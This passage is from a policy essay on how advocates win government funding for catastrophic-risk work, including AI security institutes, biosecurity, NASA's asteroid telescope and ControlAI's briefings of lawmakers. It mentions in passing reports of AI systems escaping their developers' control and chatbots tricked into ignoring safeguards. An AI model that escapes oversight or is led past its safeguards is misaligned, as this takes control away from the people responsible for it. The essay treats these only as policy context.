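- Prepare for a crisis, such as a wave of AI-enabled attacks on power or water supplies. Any government would want to be ready for that, and the preparations could also give early warning of something worse.

Whittlestone insists that a policy must "genuinely" serve the other goal, and warns advocates against introducing safety measures under false pretences. The remaining approach is to expect political interest to rise and fall, and to have proposals ready for when an accident or a startling new ability makes ministers pay attention.

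Britain's October 2026 package looks much like the three examples. It included £165 million for AI-based detection of biological threats and for medical countermeasures, £120 million for the institute, and £130 million for two projects that use AI to strengthen cyber defences. There is no evidence that Whittlestone's article influenced it. The package also suggests a limit to the approach, because only the institute's share, less than a third of these sums, was for studying how AI systems behave. The rest would help against people who misuse AI, or against ordinary diseases and hackers, but would do little about a model that its own developers couldn't control.

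Still, keeping the institute going under another name proved useful later. When Burnham wanted to know how serious the danger was, he had a team of scientists with years of experience testing the models, and they told him plainly. If advocates had refused to work under the security label in 2025, they might have had no such team to rely on. By the time Burnham took office, the institute was also important enough that he moved it into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet when he abolished DSIT, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported.

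### Other explanations for the money

It would be easy to conclude that security and growth arguments won this funding, but the timing supports several other explanations.

ChatGPT is probably the most important explanation for the funding. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and within five months Sunak's government had announced £100 million for a subject that few ministers had discussed before. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, came too late to explain that money, since it was published on 30 May 2023, about five weeks after the British announcement. But the statement may well have helped to change what the money was for, since the taskforce turned to extreme risks that summer.

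Summits mattered too. Sunak was hosting world leaders at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and needed something to announce. The United States unveiled its own institute the same week. Sunak also had a strong personal interest in AI safety, and Burnham, from the opposing party, credited him with setting up the British institute.

The British institute's later budgets may have resulted more from a promise by Sunak's government than from Kyle's renaming of the institute. At the launch in 2023, ministers promised to maintain its 2024/25 funding as a yearly amount for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. Steady funding until 2029/30 is roughly what one would expect if the new government kept that promise. The security label might have made the promise easier to keep, but nobody can say what the funding would have been without it.

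The new label may have mattered more in the United States, where the institute might have been closed if it had not been renamed. Trump had already revoked the order behind it, and Lutnick associated its standards with censorship and regulation. If the change did save the institute, it preserved the old budget rather than increasing it, and it ended the institute's stated interest in loss of control.

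Britain added the £120 million in October 2026, after months of reports about AI systems escaping their developers' control. The suspected AI-enabled attack on Britain's work and pensions department came a month later, so it can't have prompted the funding. Frightening incidents can't be the whole explanation either, because American officials heard the same reports. Trump responded with a voluntary pact, and Congress has yet to decide whether the American centre will get its $28 million.

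## How the justification changes which projects are chosen

The argument used to win funding for a programme can also change which projects it funds. The American AI institute, for example, kept its budget after it was renamed but stopped stating an interest in whether people could keep control of AI. Officials who approve a programme for one reason tend to choose its projects for the same reason, and the projects that do most for everyday health may not be those that do most to prevent a catastrophe.

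### Two ways to spend the same budget

Suppose four projects cost the same and a government can afford two of them. The scores are hypothetical, and the two columns use different units.

| Project | Everyday benefit | Catastrophe protection |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory upgrades | 90 | 2 |
| Wastewater sequencing | 60 | 6 |
| High-grade respirators | 15 | 9 |
| Refuge for survivors | 0 | 7 |

A government that ranks the projects by everyday benefit buys the laboratory upgrades and the sequencing, which provide 150 units of everyday benefit and 8 of protection. If it ranks them by protection, it buys the respirators and the refuge, which provide 15 units of everyday benefit and 16 of protection.

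It could also buy the sequencing and the respirators, which together provide 15 units of protection and 75 of everyday benefit. That is one unit less protection than under the protection ranking, but five times the everyday benefit.

The government should buy the laboratory upgrades and the sequencing if a unit of protection is worth less than about 11 units of everyday benefit, and the respirators and the refuge if it is worth more than 60. Between those values, sequencing and respirators are the best pair, so people with very different views about catastrophe could agree on them. But an advocate who mentions only everyday benefits in effect asks the government to value protection at zero, which favors the laboratory upgrades and the sequencing.

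In this example, ranking by everyday benefit selects the pair of projects that provides the least protection, 8 units, because the projects with the largest everyday benefits happen to protect least. Choosing a pair at random would provide 12 units on average. Ranking by everyday benefit would have provided all 16 units if the everyday scores had followed the same order as the protection scores, and about 12 if the two had been unrelated.

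Correlation measures how closely two qualities go together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). If the list of projects is long, both qualities follow a bell curve, and protection tends to rise in a straight line with everyday benefit, the correlation equals the share of the possible improvement in protection, compared with choosing at random, that ranking by everyday benefit achieves. An advocate who talks only about everyday benefits loses little of that improvement at a correlation of 0.9, but half of it at 0.5. The correlation in the example is about −0.86, so a lottery would do better than the everyday ranking.

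Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for real biosecurity projects. It is probably positive for disease surveillance and vaccine research, but it can't stay positive once refuges are included.

The everyday argument might also enlarge the budget. If it persuaded the government to buy three projects instead of two, the government would add the respirators under the everyday ranking and get 17 units of protection, more than it would get from the top two projects in the protection ranking. The 2021 negotiations give little reason to count on a larger budget, since by KFF's figures Democrats cut pandemic preparedness much more deeply than general public health.

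### Would a cost-benefit policy do almost as well?

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They claim that if the government funded every catastrophe-reducing measure that passes a cost-benefit test, it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as it would under a "strong longtermist policy", which rests on the argument about future generations that they say goes too far.

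Shulman and Thornley's first reason is that governments currently spend so little on preventing catastrophes that many of the best ways to save lives soon are also among the best ways to prevent extinction. AI safety research and pandemic defences rank high on both counts. A chart of measures illustrates this, but they call the positions on it provisional, so it isn't evidence for the claim.

Nuclear war is their exception, because on Ord's estimates a full-scale nuclear war this century is 50 times as likely as one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a very good way to save people alive today but a less efficient way to prevent extinction. A longtermist with the same budget would probably move some of the money to AI and pandemics. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a nuclear war would leave the survivors more vulnerable to later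 catastrophes.

Their second reason is diminishing returns. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Paying the world's biomedical researchers to do safer work would halve the first probability, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point. Measures that fail the cost-benefit test would also achieve less, because better measures would already have reduced the risk.

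The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't fully support "almost as much". If only one of the two measures passed the test, the cost-benefit policy would remove half a point out of a possible three-quarters, two-thirds of what the longtermist policy would achieve.

Shulman and Thornley's main package has a similar problem. Their best guess is that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade only from 1.85% to 1.35%, which leaves nearly three-quarters of the risk for a more ambitious government to work on. A full cost-benefit policy might go beyond that package, which would help their case. But their claim holds only if the remaining risk is much harder to reduce, and they mostly assert this rather than show it.

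### Refuges and what citizens would pay for them

Some measures seem to fall outside a cost-benefit policy. Shulman and Thornley call them pure longtermist goods, which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive now. The main example is a refuge. It would save at most a small portion of the present population, so its value in lives saved is low, but even a fairly small group of survivors might be able to rebuild civilisation.

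Their solution is to count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein have argued that people are worse off when a policy violates their moral commitments, and that agencies should measure this loss by what people would pay to uphold those commitments. In one precedent, the US Justice Department appraised a rule on access to buildings and noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs valued access for those who do at only pennies each.

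By the same logic, if Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year to humanity's long-term survival, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley think that would be enough to build extensive refuges.

The paper assumes the $5 figure rather than taking it from a survey. It does cite a 2019 study in which the share of people who judged extinction to be uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. This suggests that opinions can change, though respondents could agree that extinction is uniquely bad without paying anything.

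Shulman and Thornley expect longtermists to increase what citizens are willing to pay by making their case in public. Advocates who never mention the far future won't create that willingness, so their government will have no grounds for funding a refuge.

More basically, the near-equivalence claim gives only limited support to co-benefit framing because the cost-benefit test counts the lives a measure would save in a catastrophe. In the invented example, a government using the test would put a substantial value on each unit of protection, so respirators could beat laboratory upgrades. It would probably reject the refuge, whose protection consists mostly of rebuilding after almost everyone has died. That would leave it with sequencing and respirators, which provide 15 of the 16 available units, so the near-equivalence claim holds in this example. But a government that had heard only about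 everyday gains would get 8 units.

Some actual spending seems to have been distorted in the same way. Shulman and Thornley put US biosecurity spending at about $3 billion in 2019 and say that much of it is "ill-suited to combatting the most extreme biological threats". Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* makes the same criticism of most government spending on health security, and recommends defences that work against any pathogen. Founders Pledge was asking philanthropists to fill the gap through its own fund, and neither source breaks the spending down. But the criticism fits the anthrax stockpiles and the smallpox vaccination campaign, which officials had defended on security grounds. A narrow security argument can therefore distort the choice of projects, as an argument from everyday benefits can.

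### Why one project is rarely best for two purposes

Members of the effective altruism movement call a related mistake "suspicious convergence". The usual illustration is an opera lover who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When a friend replies that she cares more about human welfare, the opera lover claims that giving to the opera is best for that too. Opera may well do something for human welfare, but a donor could fund thousands of other things, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the same one were best for both the arts and human welfare.

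The best project for everyday health may not be the best against a catastrophe, even if projects that are good at one are generally good at the other. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but Olympic sprinters and javelin throwers are different people, partly because each trains in ways that don't help with the other sport. Chance also matters, because only one project can be the best for everyday health, while dozens may be nearly as good, and one of those will probably be better against a catastrophe. The same project is more likely to be best at both when there are few to choose from or the two qualities are very closely linked.

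An engineer designing the best possible sewage-testing network for measles would rely on PCR and leave out most of the metagenomic sequencing that might catch an unexpected virus.

The near-equivalence claim deserves some of the same suspicion, because it would be very convenient for longtermists if a policy that voters would accept were also nearly the best one for the distant future. The claim may still be true, and unlike the opera lover, Shulman and Thornley qualify theirs with "almost" and give reasons for it. But readers should check how large the gap between the two policies is.

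There is no particular reason to doubt the weaker claim that a popular project also provides fairly good protection. But an advocate who has found such a project may stop looking for one that protects better.

### When the original problem goes away

The post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* raises a similar concern about AI regulation. Suppose advocates win rules by warning about chatbots that help people make biological weapons, or that users can trick into ignoring safeguards. Companies could spend heavily on fixing those faults, satisfy the regulator, and keep building more powerful systems that might escape human control.

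The advocates would then have to tell the same politicians that there was another danger all along. By then, many people would have accepted the rules for the original reasons and would expect the economic benefits of AI once companies complied. According to the post, warnings about a dangerous technology can also make a government want more of it, because an intelligence agency may focus mainly on what the technology can do.

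Readers of the post raised good objections. An advocate can support modest measures and also mention extinction, and the experience and contacts gained from passing one law may help with the next. Flawed rules also establish that AI is an industry that needs oversight.

One reader explained the disagreement with illustrative numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI develops slowly enough for partial measures to help, and that they succeed half the time if it does. Partial measures then have a 40% chance of success overall, compared with 5% for a more ambitious strategy that works equally well however fast AI develops. The choice of strategy therefore depends a good deal on how much time is left, and someone who expected very fast progress would reach the opposite conclusion. The post's writer now says that it no longer fully represents their views.

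Research budgets could go wrong in the same way, because a ministry that pays for work on misuse has no obvious reason to keep paying once misuse seems to be under control. Of the two AI institutes, the British one kept its alignment research under the security label, which suggests that this outcome is a risk but not certain.

A project can also change after it is funded. If a sewage-testing team must report on measles every year, its managers have a reason to improve the measles test and cut whatever doesn't help with it. They might replace most of their sequencing machines with PCR, which would raise the project's everyday benefit from, say, 60 to 70 and reduce its protection from 6 to 2. To legislators, it would look like the same programme with better results.

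Documented cases of this kind are hard to find. The clearest example of a project whose aims changed with its funding source comes from astronomy, and those aims shifted towards protection.

### NASA's asteroid-finding telescope

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids and comets at least a kilometre wide that come near the Earth. NASA did so, and in 2005 Congress asked it to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide within 15 years. Objects of that size are much harder to spot. In June 2020 an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres wide passed closer to the Earth than the Moon is, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. An impact could have levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres away, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

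An infrared telescope in space is well suited to this search because dark asteroids reflect little visible light but glow with heat from the Sun. The amount of heat is also a good guide to their size. The National Academies' *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019) estimated that a first measurement from such a telescope would give an asteroid's mass to within a factor of 4, compared with a factor of 20 for a visible-light telescope on the ground.

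The astronomer Amy Mainzer and her colleagues proposed a telescope of this kind, called NEOCam, for NASA's Discovery programme, a competition for medium-sized planetary science missions. NEOCam lost in one round. In the next, it became one of five finalists in September 2015, each of which received $3 million for design work (Cowing, 2015, *NASA Cancels B612 Sentinel Agreement and Then Picks JPL NEOCam*). NASA again chose other missions but gave NEOCam another year of funding, according to *No Launch for NASA's NEOCam Worries Asteroid Hunters*.

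The competition rewarded science, and its judges relied heavily on a survey of research priorities that planetary scientists produce every ten years. The survey then in use explicitly excluded the danger from asteroids. The National Academies concluded that there was "a bias against selection" of missions meant mainly for planetary defence (protecting the Earth from impacts). The B612 Foundation's *B612 Response to National Science and Technology Council report* had already quoted a physicist's complaint that planetary defence was "forced to compete with other science missions". The foundation had worked on a rival telescope, so it had its own reasons to want a different process, but the independent experts at the National Academies agreed with the complaint.

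They recommended in 2019 that planetary defence missions should no longer have to compete against science missions. That September, NASA's head of science announced that the agency would fund the NEOCam telescope directly, SpaceNews reported. NASA retired the NEOCam name, and the new mission, NEO Surveyor, had only planetary defence objectives, according to UCLA's *History and Status* (2024).

This case looks a lot like the invented example, with science in place of everyday benefit. The telescope had scientific merit. It reached the final five, and one of the chairs of the next ten-year survey later called it a "scientifically rich mission". But it was probably the best available project only for finding asteroids, and NASA firmly backed it only when it judged the telescope for that purpose. The 2015 finalists were competing to fly as early as 2020, but NASA was still building NEO Surveyor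 in October 2026 (NASA, 2026).

The comparison has limits. Science is not an everyday benefit, and a 140-metre asteroid could destroy a city but would not kill 5 billion people. NASA may also have been right that the winning missions were better science.

The new route did not secure the telescope's funding either. In 2022 the ten-year survey covered planetary defence for the first time and endorsed the telescope. Weeks earlier, NASA had cut its request for the telescope's next year from a projected $174.2 million to $39.9 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. A NASA official said the agency had to set priorities. The project eventually received $90 million. The auditors blame funding constraints for raising its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delaying its launch from 2026 to 2028. It might still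 launch in late 2027, according to a later House hearing covered in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*.

### Ways to limit the loss

One remedy is to reserve part of a budget for protection. The 2019 experts suggested a separate series of planetary defence missions, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Space-Based Infrared Telescope for Planetary Defense Gets Boost from National Academies*.

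In the invented example, a government could spend half its budget on the project with the largest everyday benefit and half on the one with the most protection. It would buy laboratory upgrades and respirators, which together provide 11 units of protection and 105 of everyday benefit. This is more protection than the everyday ranking provides, but sequencing gets no funding because it ranks first on neither measure, even though the best compromise includes it. Separate budgets work well for specialised projects such as refuges, but badly for projects that do fairly well on both measures.

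A reserved share can also be too small. In 2019 NASA's planetary defence office had about $160 million a year and was already paying for a spacecraft to test whether a collision could deflect an asteroid, so it would have struggled to afford a telescope as well. The office is still part of a directorate that mainly does science. In May 2025 the office had one full-time civil servant, and the NASA Office of Inspector General expected its funding to drop sharply after 2027, with no further missions in the budget. NASA staff had drafted a study of these problems in 2023, but the agency never released it because the staff expected its leaders to resist.

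A second remedy is to assess how each project would perform in a severe scenario and reject any that would do too little. If the government in the example required at least 5 units of protection and then ranked the remaining projects by everyday benefit, it would buy sequencing and respirators, the best compromise. But the result depends on the minimum chosen. A minimum of 2 would exclude no projects, and a minimum of 7 would exclude sequencing and leave only the respirators and the refuge.

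Applicants would also have an incentive to exaggerate their protection scores, so the test needs a measure that outsiders can check. NEO Surveyor, for example, has to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids wider than 140 metres within five years. The auditors contrast measurable targets like this with NASA's goal of increasing its contributions to international cooperation, which has no target or deadline.

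Biosecurity officials would find such a target harder to write, because nobody can count the viruses that someone might design, whereas astronomers can estimate the number of asteroids. Officials could still ask how many people would be infected with an unfamiliar virus before sewage monitoring detected it.

The third remedy is to state both purposes in law. Congress did something like this in 2005, when it added warning of and protection against dangerous asteroids to NASA's official purposes. But it provided no dedicated money for the search, and NASA missed the 2020 deadline. By April 2025 astronomers had found only about 45% of the larger objects. In 2022 Congress passed another law telling NASA to continue with the telescope, but then gave it too little money to stay on schedule, according to Bloomberg Government's *NASA Plans Cuts, Delay for Mission to Find Dangerous Asteroids*.

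The 2005 law was still useful because it gave people outside the project a standard to hold NASA to. In 2020 the auditors recommended that NASA seek enough funding to meet the legal target. NASA agreed and later committed money to the telescope. The 2022 law also requires a progress report every year until NASA reaches 90%. A law on sewage testing could set a similar standard by requiring the CDC to look for unknown pathogens as well as measles, and to report on both. A later director who wanted to drop the sequencing would have to explain the decision to Congress.

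Shulman and Thornley would go further and write the decision rule into executive orders and legislation. Agencies would have to count the lives a measure could save in a catastrophe, plus the amount citizens would pay for the sake of future generations, and could spend no more than the total justified. This would stop officials from treating protection as worthless, though Congress could still ignore the result when allocating money.

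Officials cannot reserve money for a danger, test projects against it or write it into law without naming it, so advocates who never mention catastrophe cannot ask for any of these safeguards.

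## Arguing openly from extinction, and the question of honesty

Some advocates begin with the risk of extinction. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its staff request meetings with lawmakers, tell them that AI could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement about the risk. The group's British campaign is the main test so far of whether politicians will accept this argument.

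### What happened in 140 briefings

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is García Martínez's first-hand account of the campaign. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, usually with a colleague. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. About 42% of the briefings were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament, so most of the early meetings came from cold emails.

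The statement opens with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The staff and MPs who saw it first all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster.

About a third of the lawmakers ControlAI met had signed by May 2025, according to García Martínez's earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. A comparison of British campaigns, co-written by a member of the Torchbearer Community who posts as lgonza, put the rate at 48.5% a year later. That figure excludes politicians who supported the campaign before their meeting or signed without one.

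The rise has several possible causes. The briefers had practised, and supporters began introducing their colleagues once 40 or 50 people had signed. Deepfakes and faster AI progress were making the subject harder to ignore.

The briefers had learned to show lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction, whose signatories include the people building the technology, rather than assert the danger on their own authority. A lawmaker who hears "AI poses an extinction risk" from a stranger will ask how, and the stranger then has to prove it.

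ControlAI's own statement combines extinction with other arguments. After the first sentence, which is about extinction, signatories agree that specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services, and that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. They then ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation. The mention of growth reassures lawmakers that nobody is asking them to give up medical AI. Growth is not a co-benefit here, because regulating superintelligence does not produce it. Signatories also do not have to believe that AI could end humanity, since the first sentence only reports what eminent people have said.

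Still, the prediction that nobody would sign was wrong, which gives advocates less reason to avoid the word "extinction" for fear of ridicule. The campaign can't show whether the word helped, because nobody gave similar lawmakers the same briefing with a statement about jobs or child safety, which might have won fewer signatures or more.

The lawmakers weren't a random sample either. ControlAI wrote to everyone it could, but people who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are presumably more open to worrying about it than those who ignore the email. A backbencher also risks very little by signing, particularly when the request is for something the government has already promised, and signing took no money from any other budget.

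### Other campaigns for signatures

The comparison by lgonza and a co-author covers eight other British campaigns and ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Torchbearer works with ControlAI, some of whose staff founded it, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors declare all this. Their figures allow a rough check:

| Campaign | Names | Period | Names per year |
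|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |

The last two campaigns counted only MPs, and both recruited them much faster than ControlAI did. About half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are MPs, or roughly 35 a year. But both campaigns had large advantages. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had at least 120 staff and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. When the People's Pledge started, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and a subject that most lawmakers had never considered.

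Collecting supporters' names is also only a means of changing policy. The Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, had the support of 412 MPs, nearly two-thirds of the House of Commons. ControlAI has signed up fewer than one in ten parliamentarians.

Who the supporters are matters more for funding, because ministers and the Treasury set British budgets. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The group briefed the prime minister's office, but most of its supporters are backbenchers and peers, who don't set budgets, though they can embarrass ministers.

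### Two debates and a bill

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech and asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction. The minister, Lord Leong, did not do so, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He answered the lawmakers who had raised extinction partly by pointing to the AI Security Institute and its alignment fund, and partly with the economic argument that "Trust is what turns safety into growth."

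Three weeks later the Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hansard (2026) shows that most speakers accepted that the danger was serious but disagreed about the remedy. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation the only hope. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium could not be enforced, and Baroness Neville-Jones doubted that one was possible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first.

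Markham also came closest to asking for money. He wanted heavy investment in checking whether AI models were aligned and in finding ways to switch them off, and said there was probably no limit to the resources Britain should put into this. An argument from extinction can therefore persuade someone to support spending even if they reject the policy its advocates prefer. ControlAI wasn't asking for spending, so nobody knows how many of its supporters would agree with him.

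The campaign then produced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* says the bill would ban superintelligent AI in Britain and create powers to monitor and control AI development. Those powers would presumably require staff and a budget. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Andy Burnham in support, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government refused to back the bill, but ministers were exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law without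 government support.

Extinction had become less prominent by this stage. The bill defines superintelligence by the serious damage it could do to the security of the United Kingdom. Sobel told MPs that it would be like a rogue power stationed inside Britain's data centres, and that the country had to "take back control" to be truly sovereign. He again called it a national security threat in an article for PoliticsHome. Other supporters are blunter about extinction. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, wrote that superintelligence could "extinguish humanity" and that no state had an interest in building it.

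The letter and the bill may have helped the AI Security Institute win its extra £120 million in October, since a government that has just refused a ban may want to show that it is taking other action. But the Treasury's stated reasons were growth and security, so the campaign's contribution is unknown.

American politicians have also begun to speak openly about extinction. In September 2026 a growing number called for new AI rules after two researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Later that month Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A new department would cost money, but the bill was unlikely to pass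 in a Republican Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

### An American law that names existential risk

Congress had already addressed human extinction in law. In 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and a version of it passed that December as part of the yearly defence policy act. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It required the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess such risks, including severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. They also had to plan how to meet civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe and test the plan in an exercise.

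In its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in October 2024, RAND judged that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

Naming extinction did not stop the act from passing, and the act led to a serious official study. But it created no programme to reduce any of the risks, and a defence policy act cannot appropriate money. The law ran to more than 4,000 pages, so few members probably noticed the definition or voted for the law because of this part. The PREVENT Pandemics Act, which passed in the same month on more familiar grounds, also brought little money. Congress seems to approve studies and new offices easily, whatever the argument for them.

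### When is it dishonest to leave extinction out?

Suppose an advocate worried mainly about engineered viruses visits a county health director and talks only about measles, telling him that sewage testing gave Mesa County an early warning in 2025. This is true and a good reason for him to want the testing, even though it isn't her main reason. Similarly, a doctor worried about lung cancer may tell a teenager that smoking causes bad breath, and nobody would call that lying.

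Whether her silence about engineered viruses is honest is harder to judge, and depends on what the director is deciding. If he is buying a PCR test for measles, her other worries don't affect whether it is a good purchase. But if she wants him to pay an extra $300,000 a year for metagenomic sequencing, most of the case for the extra money is that sequencing might catch a virus nobody expected, and leaving this out hides what he would be paying for. She would also be lying if he asked why her organisation cares about sewage and she answered "measles".

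It would be plainly dishonest to tell him that sequencing is better than PCR at finding measles. Co-benefit framing creates a temptation to exaggerate like this, though it doesn't require it. When a programme's everyday benefits fall short of its cost, an advocate who has decided never to mention catastrophe can either ask for a smaller programme or inflate the benefits. Inflating them is also imprudent, because an auditor can check them far more easily than a claim about extinction.

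Honesty is hardest to judge in promises about the future. In 2021, the White House said pandemic preparedness would create jobs but did not estimate how many. It may have believed this. Part of the appeal of such a vague promise is that it is difficult to call false.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

One defence of co-benefit framing is that people in a democracy often support the same policy for different reasons. In 1995 Cass Sunstein gave the name "incompletely theorized agreements" to cases where people agree on an outcome but not on the principles behind it. Judges who disagree about the purpose of free speech, for example, can still agree that a particular speaker should win. Sunstein saw this as a strength of the law, because people would rarely decide anything if they had to agree on first principles, and because those who lose a narrow case can keep their deepest beliefs.

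Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in 2021. Researchers worried about present harms such as bias and those worried about more distant, extreme dangers often saw each other as rivals. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies that each wanted for its own reasons, while still disagreeing about which dangers matter most.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a senator must accept longtermism before voting for sewage testing, but a weaker defence of advocates who don't disclose their reasons. In the cases that Sunstein and Stix and Maas describe, everybody knows that their reasons differ and can bargain accordingly. Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn, for example, gave their different reasons in the same press release. A health director who thinks the advocate shares his interest in measles hasn't agreed to set their differences aside, because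 he doesn't know they have any.

Agreements of this kind also tend to break down when the policy has to change. Two people can support the same network for different reasons until its budget is halved, and then one wants to keep the PCR and the other the sequencing. If each had known the other's reason, they could have agreed in advance on a minimum for both.

### Longtermists who bind themselves

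As a different safeguard, Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit, in politics, to asking for no more catastrophe prevention than a cost-benefit test would justify. A voter might reasonably fear that someone who cares about trillions of future people would accept almost any sacrifice from the present, and the commitment is meant to rule this out.

Co-benefit framing changes what advocates ask for, but it doesn't require them to hide what they believe. It works better if they are open, because a promise not to demand underground colonies reassures only people who know that someone might want them. An advocate could tell a finance minister that she cares most about the distant future, that she doesn't expect the minister to agree, and that the programme is worth its price to people alive today. The minister can then check the sums without trusting the advocate's motives.

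The commitment would be hard to enforce. No organisation can bind everyone who holds a moral view, and a longtermist who came to think extinction was close would have a strong reason to break the commitment. Shulman and Thornley can reply that breaking it would gain little, because on their account a cost-benefit policy achieves almost as much as a far more expensive one. If the gap between the two policies is larger than they think, longtermists would have more to gain by breaking it.

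Checking the arithmetic is also less of a safeguard when the most important number is a judgement. A longtermist who sincerely wants a programme funded may settle on a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points where a neutral analyst would have chosen 0.03, and on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures that difference decides whether their package passes a cost-benefit test. This is a reason for analysts to disclose their motive along with the estimate, as scientists disclose who paid for a drug trial.

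### The case for saying it anyway

García Martínez advises advocates never to change their message to please a party or avoid upsetting someone. People will discover the inconsistency, and an advocate who hides the problem gives up the chance to persuade anyone of it. Lawmakers compare what they hear, so an advocate should use only arguments that others can repeat.

That is sound advice about claims, but advocates can still choose what to emphasise. García Martínez also recommends choosing examples that will resonate with the particular listener, and ControlAI's supporters speak of sovereignty in one place and extinction in another. The rule forbids telling a Conservative that the risk is mainly about China while telling a Labour member that it is mainly about jobs. An advocate who tells everyone about both measles and engineered viruses, in whichever order suits the listener, would satisfy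 it.

A second argument is about the consequences of journalists finding out. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this network was steering Washington towards speculative dangers and away from present harms, perhaps to the benefit of AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. In December leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties complained to NIST about plans to award AI safety research money without an open process. Politico reported that the expected recipients included RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

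The funding was not secret, since Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, but Politico could present it as a discovery because few people in Washington had known about it or understood the beliefs behind it. Candour would not have fully protected the network. Many critics objected to the concern with extinction itself, and would have objected just as strongly if every fellow had announced it on the first day. The committee complained about procedure, which no statement of motives would have fixed. Nobody has measured how much these stories reduced trust, or whether any programme lost funding because of them.

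The last argument is about who will defend a programme later. Andrea (2026), of ControlAI, writes that without real understanding and conviction, governments will not bear the costs of preventing extinction or stay vigilant when political and economic circumstances change. A legislator who voted for sequencing because of measles has no reason to object to replacing it with a cheaper measles test, while one who knew about engineered viruses could at least explain what the county would lose.

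Understanding a risk helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a lawmaker will keep prioritizing it. Sanders made an eloquent case for pandemic preparedness in 2005, then put Medicare benefits first in 2021. Informed supporters also lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, spent years building a group of more than 130 MPs, and the 2024 election reduced it to 49. Lawmakers who stay in office may find measles much easier to explain to voters than superintelligence. García Martínez found that parliamentarians hesitate to speak on a subject unless they can put the argument in their own words.

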